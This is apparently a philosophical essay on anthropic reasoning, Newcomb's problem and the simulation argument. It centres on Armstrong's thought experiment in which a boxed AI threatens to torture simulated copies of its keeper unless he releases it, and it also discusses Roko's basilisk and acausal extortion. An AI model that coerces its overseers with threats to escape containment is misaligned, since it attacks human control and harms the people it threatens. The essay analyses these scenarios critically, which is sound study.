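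The problem with SIA is that it makes Dave 91% sure that somebody will keep a promise that started with a 1% chance of being kept, only because the promise was so large. If he had promised a hundred times as many copies, he would be 99.9% sure. A colleague who knew that nobody was simulating her would still put the chance at 1%. This is Adam's trick in reverse, since Adam becomes confident that a deer will come by promising to create many people who are not in his position if it doesn't, while Dave becomes confident that he will succeed by promising to create many people who are in his position if he does.

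*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a similar way to win a lottery. A person who runs as a computer program buys a ticket with one chance in a billion of winning, in a quantum lottery where every ticket wins in some branch of reality. The program is suspended just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies of the person for ten seconds, long enough to see the result, and then merges them into one. If experience multiplies with the number of copies, the person should expect, at odds of about a thousand to one, to wake up and see a winning screen. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept this conclusion but did not think he had a satisfactory way to avoid it.

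Bostrom objects to SIA with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and the evidence so far is evenly balanced. Relying on SIA, the philosopher tells them that the larger universe is almost certainly real, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Carlsmith thinks SIA is the better theory anyway, and that people should consider accepting this result. A keeper who agrees can take a lot of comfort from an unlikely promise, but his confidence that his descendants will keep it comes from the number of copies they would make rather than from any evidence about them.

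### What happens to the people in the box?

The AI tortures a million copies in both worlds, whichever rule Dave follows, so dilution saves nobody.

This is no objection if Dave is purely self-interested. He wants to know what will happen to him if he refuses, and a 9% chance of torture is much better than a 99% chance. But he gains information at best. If he is in the AI's box, he will be tortured after refusing, no matter how many parties take place in a distant galaxy.

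An altruistic Dave has much less reason to be interested, because he wants fewer people to suffer and doesn't mind whether he is one of them. He may think the parties are worth having in themselves, but the guests wouldn't need to have spent five minutes at a terminal first, as critics of Turchin's similar scheme pointed out. If he had a share of a galaxy to spend on doing good, it would be odd to use it to simulate his own worst morning followed by a party.

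The suffering of people in a torture simulation matters no less when people in happy simulations outnumber them. Most people would accept one chance in a trillion of something terrible in exchange for a modest benefit. By the same reasoning, someone who had already run a trillion happy simulations of a society could run one more as a private torture chamber and treat it as a negligible risk to everyone. But the people in that last simulation are certain to suffer. The trillion happy simulations already exist and will go on existing whatever the owner decides to do with the last one, so making it happy as well is plainly better.

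### Does running the same mind twice add anything?

Both the threat and the defence assume that a second copy of Dave at the terminal adds a second experience of being there. Bostrom (2006) defends this assumption in *Quantity of experience*. He calls it *Duplication*, the view that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two separate experiences that feel the same. The opposite view, *Unification*, is that they have only one experience between them. Bostrom treats whether there are two persons as a separate question.

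Bostrom's main argument against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact duplicate of the victim's suffering brain existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this conclusion far-fetched, and notes that such a duplicate may well exist. Current evidence suggests that the universe is infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would occur anyway.

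He also argues that Unification would make measurements poor evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get a reading of 3.1 degrees by mistake or illusion. On Duplication, such misleading experiences are rare compared with accurate ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. On Unification, each exact type of experience occurs only once, so the misleading ones would be just as common as the accurate ones.

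Bostrom found only one author, Zuboff, who explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains with identical inputs on an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. Someone who started on the left never seems to jump to the right, yet ends up there, so Zuboff infers that the person was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of matter, whatever we decide about which person is where. This answer seems sufficient, since the puzzle is about tracking a person and the number of experiences never changes.

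Unification would be a problem for both Armstrong's story and Dave's answer to it. A million or a billion copies reading the same message in the same state would share one experience. If the AI then tortured its copies in exactly the same way, there would be only one stream of torture, and identical parties would likewise amount to one party. Neither side would gain by adding exact duplicates, so each would have to make its copies' later lives differ. It is unclear how Dave, who shares a single experience at the terminal with all of them, should then divide his expectations among those lives.

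If duplicating a mind duplicates its experience, copies do add to the count, but Bostrom argues that the count may not be a whole number. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on unreliable components, each of which responds correctly only with some probability, and supposes that by luck they all get every step right. Perfectly reliable components would produce one experience, and completely random ones would produce none. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience suddenly vanishes at some exact level of unreliability in between. He suggests that the quantity falls gradually, so a machine might produce 0.85 of an experience that feels, from the inside, exactly like a whole one. He also imagines splitting one computer into two by running a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component. The number of experiences doubles when the insulation goes in, before the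 halves are moved apart.

If this is right, T and R should measure quantities of experience, and either side could change its quantity by altering its hardware. An AI with a small box might double its threat by insulating its wires, while a galaxy full of cheap, unreliable processors might contain less experience than its size suggests. Dave cannot measure how much experience either side produces.

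### Deciding without the odds

The probabilities are hard to agree on, so some people have tried to do without them. Armstrong proposes *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), a way to decide what Beauty should do when she wakes without settling what she should believe. It uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, what she values, and the fact that identical copies will decide alike.

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can work out the highest price that she would want her later selves to pay. Call the price x. If the coin lands heads, one waking Beauty loses x. If it lands tails, two each gain 1 − x. A Beauty who cares about the total gain expects

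½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy for anything below 67p. A Beauty who cares about the average gain of those who wake expects

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and should pay no more than 50p. The Beauty who cares about the total bets as if she followed SIA, and the one who cares about the average bets as if she followed SSA. Yet both of them put the chance of tails at 50% throughout. On Armstrong's view, what looked like a dispute about probability is really a difference in how much each copy cares about the others.

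The same method gives two answers for Dave. Suppose again that a reward adds one unit of welfare and torture removes S units, and ignore the harm that the AI would do if it got out. If Dave cares about the total welfare of everyone at the terminals, he should refuse when qR is greater than S × T. With the figures in the table, that means refusing if torture is less than about ten times as bad as the reward is good. If he cares about their average welfare, he should refuse only if torture is at most about a hundredth as bad as the reward is good, which no one would believe of a thousand years of torture. He doesn't have to think the promise more than 1% likely to be kept in either case. If he cares about the total, he accepts those odds because so many people would benefit if the promise were kept.

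This also explains most of what is puzzling about Adam and his deer. In Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, Adam and Eve are selfish, know who they are, and have a 50% chance of having descendants. They must choose between a coupon that pays them £1 if they have no descendants and one that pays them £1 if they have trillions of trillions. They should value the coupons equally, because their descendants have no part in the choice. They would strongly prefer the no-descendants coupon if every human began life as a rational baby who didn't yet know which human it was and could commit to a choice at that stage. They would also prefer it if there were no such stage but all humans agreed to choose as they would have wanted to in that state of ignorance. Dave at his terminal is like one of those babies, because he doesn't know which of the people reading the message he is, and all of them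 are making the same choice.

A follower of causal decision theory may object that ADT assumes too much by treating the copies' choices as linked, when none of them affects any other. Armstrong answers that even such a person would want their future copies to decide this way. Another objection is that ADT doesn't tell Dave what will happen to him. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, came close to Armstrong's view in comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, concluding that agents who can copy themselves should not base decisions on probabilities of this kind. But Dai conceded that many of our preferences are about experiences we expect to have, as when a person is due to be tortured in an hour, and saw no obvious way to translate those preferences into the new theory.

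The problem is worst for selfish people. Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty's bets depend on what she counts as herself. If she cares only about one particular body, she bets in line with SIA. If, in a world with only one waking Beauty, she would care about whichever body had her mind, she bets in line with SSA. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. The defence appeals mainly to a keeper who is worried about himself, and he would have to decide what he means by "himself" before he could use ADT to work out whether to refuse.

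## How is the comparison with Newcomb's problem supposed to work?

Dave's resolution cannot change whether he is in a simulation, just as taking one box or both in Newcomb's problem cannot change what the opaque box holds. One-boxers still leave the $1,000 behind, because people who do so nearly always find the million. If they are right, it may also make sense for Dave to promise to run his simulations, on the grounds that people who make such promises tend to be in such simulations themselves.

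The fullest version of this comparison involves no threat. In *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015), a LessWrong user called crmflynn asked whether people alive today could improve their chances of an afterlife by working to build one for others. Our descendants would simulate worlds much like ours, populated by new people rather than copies. When a simulated person died, the program would move them into a very long but finite second life, where they could rejoin people they had loved. The first life in such a *kind simulation* would look just like ours, so if kind simulations far outnumber unsimulated worlds, we are probably in one already.

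crmflynn argued that people who take one box should want their society to build kind simulations, because that would be evidence that they already live in one. The title refers to Calvin because Calvinists are an older example of the same behaviour. They believe that God has already decided whom to save and that nobody can change the decision, yet they go to church and keep the rules, as a saved person would. The post also comes close to Dave's defence when it considers cruel simulations. crmflynn wrote that if some people might build hells, others have a reason to build as many heavens as they can, like someone pouring white marbles into an urn to lower their chance of drawing the black one.

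### The simulation argument

The proposal relies on an argument that Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, set out for *ancestor simulations*, which recreate the mental history of a whole civilisation like ours. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive to become technologically mature, g the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

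simulated share = fgN / (fgN + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running ancestor simulations, and each of those runs a million. Then fgN is 10, and about 91% of people like us are simulated. Bostrom thinks N could be far larger than a million. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate all human thought to date in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. So at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations survive to maturity, almost none of the survivors want to run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone like us is simulated. Bostrom defends only this three-way claim. According to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom gives the third possibility a probability of about 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers gives it about 25%.

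Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are simulated. His principle is broader than Elga's because it covers people whose experiences differ, as long as nothing in those experiences indicates who is simulated. For example, if x% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no detectable effects, someone who has never been tested for it should be x% confident of carrying it. crmflynn needs the broader principle because the people in kind simulations are not copies of us.

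The argument seems to make our own plans evidence about whether we are in a simulation. Bostrom writes that if we ever ran ancestor simulations ourselves, that would count strongly against the first two possibilities and leave the third. crmflynn illustrates the effect with made-up figures for someone who, after learning of the argument, thinks there is a 1% chance she is in a simulation. Her estimate rises to 4% when many people begin raising money and lobbying for kind simulations, to 20% when construction is under way, and to 50% when somebody switches the simulations on.

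Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, strengthens Bostrom's case for thinking that we are simulated but rejects this last inference. His argument does not require most people like us to be simulated, only that the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people be high if we ourselves are unsimulated. Say that, if we are, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 10. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations is then nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with them, while being simulated in a world with them is 100 times as likely. That makes 100 against 9 + 1, so the odds that we are simulated are 10 to 1. (Followers of SSA can object to the starting figures. By their rule, learning that one is unsimulated would itself be strong evidence that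 simulations are rare.)

Seeing simulations run in our own world, however, can be evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas draws on the philosopher Peter Lewis's point that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. Suppose an unsimulated society creates 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. If the worlds have equal populations, someone who doesn't know which she lives in should put the odds that she is simulated at 10,100 to 1. If she then sees her own society run simulations, she can rule out the 10,000 worlds that contain none. Only one of the remaining 101 is unsimulated, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. She should still think that she is simulated, but with less confidence.

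This is a serious problem for the top of crmflynn's ladder and a smaller one for the bottom. Running simulations inside a simulation takes a lot of computing power, so simulators have a reason to prevent it. Planning to run them takes almost no extra computing power. The inhabitants of a kind simulation could spend centuries making such plans and go on to their afterlife before anyone ran a simulation. Commitments can therefore be common in simulated worlds even if they are rarely fulfilled.

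### Matching the parts

| | Newcomb's problem | Kind simulations | Dave's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is already settled | Whether the opaque box is full | Whether we live in a kind simulation | Whether Dave is the original, a tortured copy or a rewarded copy |
| The choice | One box or two | Whether to commit to building kind simulations | Whether to commit to running defensive simulations |
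| What it costs | $1,000 | Money, effort and computing power | Part of a galaxy's resources |
| The prize | $1,000,000 | A long, happy afterlife | A party and a blissful life instead of torture |
| What links the choice to the settled fact | The predictor's forecast | Societies with similar reasons tend to choose alike | Dave's copies reason as he does |

The first four rows match well enough. The comparison is weakest in the last row, because neither simulation case has a predictor. If Dave is a rewarded copy, some original Dave made the promise and kept it. A Dave who makes the promise learns something about what the original would do, just as one twin's choice is evidence about the other's. The link is weaker for kind simulations, because it is between whole societies that may have little in common beyond their stage of development.

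The table leaves out a second choice. After committing, Dave must still decide whether to let the AI out. Only the commitment resembles taking one box, because the decision about the AI has ordinary effects whether or not Dave is in a simulation. If he is a simulated copy, refusing brings on either torture or a party, depending on which kind of copy he is.

### The commitment as evidence

Followers of EDT ask how much better the news would be if they committed. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under the first, which has a prior probability of 0.1, societies like ours usually go on to build so many kind simulations that nearly everyone with a life like ours is in one. Under the second, they don't, and nobody is in one. Suppose also that 90% of societies at our stage make the commitment if the first hypothesis is true, and that 30% still do if the second is true, because societies often fail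 to carry out such plans.

| | Kind simulations are common | There are none |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| And our society commits | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| And our society does not | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

If our society commits, the probability that we live in a kind simulation is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 0.25. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.63), or about 0.016. The difference is about 0.234, so followers of EDT favour committing if the afterlife is worth more than about 4.3 times what society gives up by committing.

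The same calculation gives the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem. With a predictor of accuracy a, the gap is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff when (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is accurate enough, because the prize is a thousand times the $1,000 given up. If the transparent box held $900,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

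So the larger the prize, the weaker the correlation can be. If the afterlife were worth a thousand times what a society gives up by committing, commitment rates of 30.3% under the first hypothesis and 30% under the second would be enough. crmflynn has in mind an afterlife of up to trillions of lifetimes, for which almost any correlation would be enough. crmflynn also suggests that even a convinced two-boxer might commit in case they are wrong about decision theory.

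But a correlation this small could easily be negative. If commitments were very slightly more common in unsimulated worlds, perhaps because simulators interfere with people who talk about simulations, the same enormous prize would be an equally strong reason not to commit. Nobody has data on which is true. The argument works for any positive correlation, however slight, but it still requires some assurance that the correlation is positive, and large stakes don't provide that.

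The figures of 90% and 30% also describe what whole societies do. One person's resolution, or a donation to a think tank after a death in the family (crmflynn's example), is much weaker evidence of what societies like ours will build. It may add no evidence at all if the two kinds of society differ in how much their members want kind simulations, because someone who notices how much she and her neighbours want them already has that evidence before she acts.

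Declining to commit may also be weaker evidence than the fall to 0.016 suggests. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's website on the subject, points out that most people like us could still be simulated even if only a tiny fraction of advanced civilisations ran simulations. One society's decision not to simulate others would then give its members little evidence about whether they are simulated themselves.

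### The causal answer

Followers of CDT can accept every number in the table and still see no self-interested reason to commit. The world either is already a kind simulation or isn't, and, as with the opaque box, nothing they do now can change the probability, so for them committing has only a downside. They might still commit for the sake of the future people who would enjoy the afterlife, which crmflynn thinks is a good reason in itself, but not in the hope of enjoying it themselves.

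Two-boxers can, however, learn from what other people do. crmflynn compares this to watching people leave the room where the predictor's boxes are. Anyone who comes out with one unopened box is probably a millionaire, and even a spectator who would have taken both can see that. Similarly, a two-boxer who knows that some people want to build kind simulations should think it more likely that such people have already built one of these simulations "one level up". On the figures above, her probability of an afterlife should rise from 10% to 25% when her society commits, which is very good news for her but gives her no selfish reason to help.

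CDT gives less steady advice in a case that Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* uses to argue for caution. Margaret has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. It will shut down any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program, and let the others continue for a natural lifespan. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. Her copies have the same reasons she has, so running it would be strong evidence that she is a copy. According to EDT, she should not run it. According to CDT, she should run it as long as she thinks it is less than 50% likely to kill her. But the closer she comes to running it, the more she suspects that it will kill her, and if she decides against it, she becomes confident that it would have been safe. Some causal decision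 theorists conclude that CDT recommends neither choice.

In Margaret's case, as in crmflynn's, the link comes from shared reasons instead of a predictor, but here the news is bad. Whether living in a simulation is good or bad depends on what the simulators do with people who reach the point of building simulations of their own. Greene considers whether they would upload us to paradise, but thinks this is too speculative to rely on.

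### Rules that settle who exists

In the policy-based theories, we choose a rule that every society reasoning as ours does will follow, including at least one unsimulated society. If the rule is to build kind simulations, the unsimulated society builds them, creating vast numbers of people who follow the same rule and who would otherwise never have lived. The choice of rule therefore partly determines who exists to follow it.

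Consider a man who will have children only if he expects his grandchildren to take one box. A granddaughter who finds the boxes might argue that she already exists, so she may as well take both. But if her grandfather was a good judge of character, people disposed to argue like that were never born. They are *l-zombies*, or logical zombies, people whose thoughts a computer would produce if anybody ran the right program, although nobody ever does. An l-zombie would say "I am conscious, so I must exist" if anyone ran its program. An accurate predictor can work out what an l-zombie would choose, perhaps without running the program, and act on the result. The l-zombie's choice can then affect the real world, which is why followers of UDT do not assume that they exist when they choose a rule.

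Not every correlation between a person's choice and the state of the world is worth exploiting. Suppose that humanity had an even chance of flourishing or dying out, and that long afterwards a predictor with 99% accuracy wakes a man from suspended animation. The predictor gives him a button only if humanity flourished and it expects him to press, or humanity died out and it expects him not to. If he presses the button, he will be tortured. Once he has the button, the probability that humanity flourished is 99% if he presses it and 1% if he doesn't, so EDT tells him to press if he cares enough about humanity. Yet humanity's chance of flourishing was 50% whether his rule is to press or not to press. His rule affects only when he gets the button and whether he is then tortured, so a follower of UDT does not press.

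Kind simulations differ from the button because an unsimulated society that follows the rule really does build them. A policy theorist can therefore count the commitment as having some effect, as long as the builders reason as we do. But she would not attribute the whole gap between 90% and 30% to it. Some of the gap might exist because rich and stable societies are more likely both to make grand plans and to survive long enough to carry them out. She ignores that part because it resembles the link between the lesion and smoking.

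She also has to ask who benefits. In Newcomb's problem, the same person gives up $1,000 and receives the million. With kind simulations, the unsimulated builders bear the whole burden and get no afterlife, while all the gains go to people who would not otherwise have existed. Likewise, in Dave's defence, neither the original nor the tortured copies gain anything from the parties. Whether the rule is a good one depends on whether adding happy people is an improvement, a question that doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem.

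### When the predictor runs a copy of the chooser

In one version of Newcomb's problem, even CDT can recommend taking one box. Suppose that the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the chooser and watching what the simulated person does. The simulation has to be convincing, or it would be a poor guide, so the person looking at the boxes can't tell whether she is real. Say that she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation, and that she cares only about how much money the real person ends up with. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. By the standards of CDT, taking one box is worth

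½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. She doesn't need to think that she is probably simulated, because a chance of just over 1 in 1,001 is enough.

This argument works only if the simulated person cares about the real one. If each cares only about herself, and the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as it has its answer, the simulated person has nothing to gain by taking one box. The real person gains $1,000 by taking both, so a selfish follower of CDT who doesn't know which she is takes both. The argument also doesn't apply to a predictor that uses a method other than simulation, such as studying the chooser's genes or watching people like her.

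In crmflynn's scheme, a simulated person's commitment has no such effect, because everyone in a kind simulation goes on to the afterlife whether or not they committed. That would change if the simulators chose whom to reward. Bostrom points out that simulators could not be sure they were unsimulated themselves, so everyone at every level would have to consider that someone might reward or punish them for their behaviour. Even the unsimulated civilisation would have this reason to behave well, which would strengthen the reason for everyone else, in what he calls "a truly virtuous circle". crmflynn mentions a harsher version, in which higher worlds punish lower ones that fail to build heavens. If either picture were right, a follower of CDT who thought she might be simulated would have an ordinary causal reason to commit, because her commitment could cause her own reward.

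Dave's rewarded copies are already in this position when they decide whether to refuse the AI, because their refusal causes the party. If Dave thinks it likely enough that he is one of them, then under CDT he should refuse. But CDT gives him no selfish reason to promise to run the simulations, since the promise can't turn him into a rewarded copy if he isn't one already.

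## Can the commitment work when nobody is predicting it?

In Newcomb's problem, a person who resolves to take one box gets the million because the predictor noticed the resolution beforehand and put the money in. Nobody examines Dave before deciding whether he will be the original, a victim in the AI's box or a guest at a party in a distant galaxy. His promise seems to have no predictor to act on it, so critics of the comparison doubt that it can do anything for him.

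How much this matters depends on which of the predictor's two functions the promise needs. The predictor links the choice to a hidden fact, so people who take one box usually find it full. It also responds to the choice by filling or emptying the box according to what it expects. Either function can exist without the other. The lesion in the smoking problem is linked to smoking but doesn't respond to anything, so a smoker who resolves to quit cannot shrink it. A bank that lends according to its customers' star signs responds to a forecast of who will repay, but the forecast has no link to whether they do.

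A resolution changes what someone else does only if they find out about it and care. Otherwise, it can be evidence about how things are, or it can lead the person who made it to act later.

### A boxed AI that models its keeper

Armstrong's AI can predict Dave's answer because it models him well enough to copy him, and it cares about the answer because it wants to be let out. If it foresees that he will refuse however many copies it tortures, it may never make the threat, and then nobody suffers. This is *deterrence*, which lowers the number of people tortured, whereas dilution changes only the odds of being one of them.

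Deterrence takes a very firm keeper. Let p be the probability, as the AI sees it, that Dave gives in. Let V be the value to the AI of getting out, and C the cost to it of torturing the copies if he refuses. An AI that always does what it threatens gains on average from making the threat when

p × V > (1 − p) × C.

If freedom is worth a million times as much to the AI as the computing time it would spend on torture, a chance of about one in a million that Dave will give in is enough to make the torture worthwhile. C may be lower still for a boxed AI with little else to do. Ordinary stubbornness won't deter it, so Dave needs a resolution he is almost certain to keep, and the AI has to be able to see that he has one.

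The promise of defensive simulations affects this calculation only through p. The AI cares about parties in another galaxy only because the prospect of one might make Dave more likely to refuse. If a keeper's refusal depends on the odds, an AI that can read the promise can work out how large a threat it needs. For example, if torture is 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, and Dave has promised ten billion rewarded copies, refusing becomes a bad bet for him once the AI makes more than a million copies to torture.

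By the time Dave reads the message, deterrence may already have failed. If the AI made the threat because it expected him to give in, a firm resolution last week might have prevented it, but refusing now cannot. If the AI threatens everyone regardless, no resolution would have stopped it. The remaining possibility is that the AI is still making its forecast and Dave is the model it is using. In that case his refusal can still stop the AI from threatening the original, just as a simulated chooser who takes one box causes the predictor to fill the real box.

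### A future AI that looks back

A future punisher can find out what people did, perhaps in great detail, but it could not have predicted their actions, because it did not yet exist. In July 2010, Roko tried to show how such an agent might influence people anyway. He imagined a benevolent AI, built to pursue what humanity would want on reflection. It would wish that people had created it sooner, because it could do so much good. It might therefore punish those who had known about the risks to human survival and had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should give.

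In this story, the person alive today has to be the predictor, and the AI is the chooser who comes later.

| | Newcomb's problem | Roko's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | The predictor | A person alive today |
| Who chooses afterwards | The person facing the boxes | The future AI |
| What the choice costs | The $1,000 left behind | The resources spent on torture |
| The prize | $1,000,000 | Help from people who lived before the AI |

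Most LessWrong readers rejected the argument. Their main objection was that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past conduct uses up resources and cannot make the AI exist any sooner. The site then banned the subject for several years, and some outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's readers believed Roko. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reports that the site's moderators still hear from a frightened newcomer about once a month. Raemon also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and don't worry about such threats.

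For an AI that follows CDT, the objection is decisive. A follower of FDT can't dismiss the argument so quickly. In Newcomb's problem, followers of FDT leave $1,000 behind even though the other box is already full or empty, and carrying out the torture might be a similar sacrifice for the AI. Yudkowsky conceded this in a 2014 statement, which Raemon quotes in full, but he also argued that the AI would much prefer to have people believe the threat without having to carry it out. To respond to a real threat but ignore a bluff, a person would need to know in great detail how the AI reasons. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, could acquire that knowledge even by trying.

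This is an objection about the link between the AI's choice and the human forecast. Let d be the difference that the AI's real policy makes to the probability that a person helps it, h the value of that help, and c the expected cost of the torture. Punishing people pays only if

d × h > c.

A person who vaguely imagines a future AI will imagine the same thing whether it goes on to torture people or only bluffs, so d is zero and no value of h can make up for it. One commenter on Raemon's post asked why a slight increase in the chance of cooperation wouldn't make the torture worthwhile. It might if d were slightly above zero, since h could be enormous. But d could as easily be slightly below zero, because people who believe in such a threat may try to stop the AI. Roko himself sided with those who would resist, and agreed with a critic that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks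 sooner than donations.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that people don't need detailed knowledge of the AI, because the decision to punish depends on one short piece of reasoning that a person can follow as well as a machine can. An obvious objection is that the AI could follow this reasoning and then not act on it. The post accepts that an AI that follows EDT may be able to do this. But it argues that on a policy-based theory, the same reasoning determines what both the person and the AI conclude, so if the AI can reject the argument, the person was wrong to find it convincing. That seems to concede most of the argument. The AI has a plain motive to reject it, since torture uses resources, so people who find it convincing have probably made a mistake.

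The post also discusses an argument by the LessWrong user Tailcalled. An AI that starts out following CDT has a reason to become an agent that keeps its threats and promises, since others may predict its behaviour from then on. But that reason covers only dealings that begin after the change, because changing itself cannot cause anyone to have helped it earlier. The post replies that punishing could still suit an AI that wanted to exist in as many possible worlds as it could. That may be true, but the danger then comes from an AI with a particular aim and a particular way of reasoning, and most capable machines need not have either.

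Dave's promise cannot deter a future punisher through prediction, because the punisher does not predict it. The punisher might still learn of the promise from old records or find the defensive simulations already running. But if it had nothing to gain from torture, neither discovery changes its calculation, and an AI that tortures people anyway is responding to something other than incentives.

### A torturer that wants nothing

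An indifferent torturer may copy Dave so accurately that his choices match those of its victims, but it does not respond to what he chooses. No commitment can deter an agent that was never trying to obtain anything, so Dave's commitment could help only through dilution.

Dilution is easier here in one respect. Against the boxed AI, Dave needed more than S × T rewarded copies to make refusing a better bet than giving in. An indifferent torturer offers no way to give in, so every untortured copy slightly lowers Dave's chance of being tortured, and those copies don't need blissful lives. If there were a million tortured copies, adding a million who go home after work would lower his chance of being tortured to about 50%.

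### Does anyone have to make a prediction?

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that Newcomb's problem does not need a predictor. He imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who can each take or leave a thousand dollars. One of them could describe his position as follows.

1. I can take the thousand or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now will affect whether I get it.
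3. I will get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Someone facing Newcomb's boxes could say the same, except that the third line would be "if and only if somebody predicts that I will leave my thousand." Lewis then loosens this condition. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, provided the choice does not affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about the chooser either, because a computer could signal a machine to put the money in the box. The million only has to depend on what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome would justify a prediction if anybody cared to make it.

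His best example of such a process is a replica of the chooser, placed in a replica of the predicament. It could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. It can also be a poor likeness, because its choice needs to match the chooser's only slightly more than half the time, the same threshold that applies to the predictor. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

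Dave's case has this structure. Nothing he does affects whether he is a rewarded copy, and on his plan he can be one only if the original makes the promise and keeps it. The original is a nearly perfect replica of him, so the original's decision is a potentially predictive process for his own. This likeness takes the place of the predictor's prediction, and the original's superintelligence takes the place of the predictor's response when it later runs the parties on the original's instructions.

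Dave's case does not match Lewis's exactly. Lewis's prisoner gets his million whenever the other prisoner leaves the thousand, whereas Dave gets a better chance of being somewhere pleasant. Even if the original Dave keeps his promise, neither he nor the million copies in the AI's box are rewarded.

Lewis would have taken the thousand, however closely the two prisoners resembled each other, because neither can affect the other's choice. His argument therefore challenges only people who take one box, since two-boxers already reject both one-boxing and Dave's promise. People who take one box because they resemble whatever determines its contents can't reject the promise merely because nobody predicted it.

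Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to follow his own points through. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double must throw one too. He says he *quasi-causes* the second throw, and calls this "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done." The guarantee requires an exact double. If the double threw a stone only 51% of the time when Leslie did, Leslie's throw would guarantee nothing, though it might still give a follower of EDT enough reason to throw if a large prize depended on the double's throw.

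José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher, objects that Lewis changed the prisoners' problem when he compared it with Newcomb's. If each prisoner is confident that the other will do the same, they can rule out the outcomes in which only one of them takes the thousand, and those outcomes made the dilemma puzzling. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis's view that the two problems are the same. Dave can leave this unsettled because he doesn't need his copies to be independent players in a game, and his story already assumes that they aren't.

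Caspar Oesterheld applies the same idea to strangers. He argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many distant civilisations, some of whose members decide much as we do. If we take their values into account when we act, they are more likely to take ours into account, even though no signal passes between us. Nobody has to predict any particular person. But the argument relies on a correlation between minds that evolved separately, which may be much weaker than the one between Dave and a copy who has lived through the same five minutes.

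### What do societies like ours do?

The benevolent simulations in *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* depend on this weaker sort of correlation, between whole societies. When crmflynn discussed the idea with other LessWrong users, one sceptic raised the causal objection that nothing we do can change whether our world is simulated.

Another participant replied that the sceptic was attacking a claim nobody had made. The claim was that *if societies like ours tend to build simulations*, we are more likely to be in one. This requires no influence backwards in time, because some of those societies may have built their simulations long ago. Our own society's behaviour is a sample of what such societies tend to do. The participant admitted that this sample provides very little information and that any argument of this kind is weak.

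The sceptic then asked how many "societies like ours" anyone had observed, and what the ones unlike ours looked like. crmflynn answered with the example of the Sentinelese, an island people who avoid outsiders. Someone who knows nothing about their customs can still estimate how likely they are to practise cannibalism, because anthropologists have recorded what many other societies do. The sceptic replied that this works because there are many societies to compare, but we know of only one technological civilisation.

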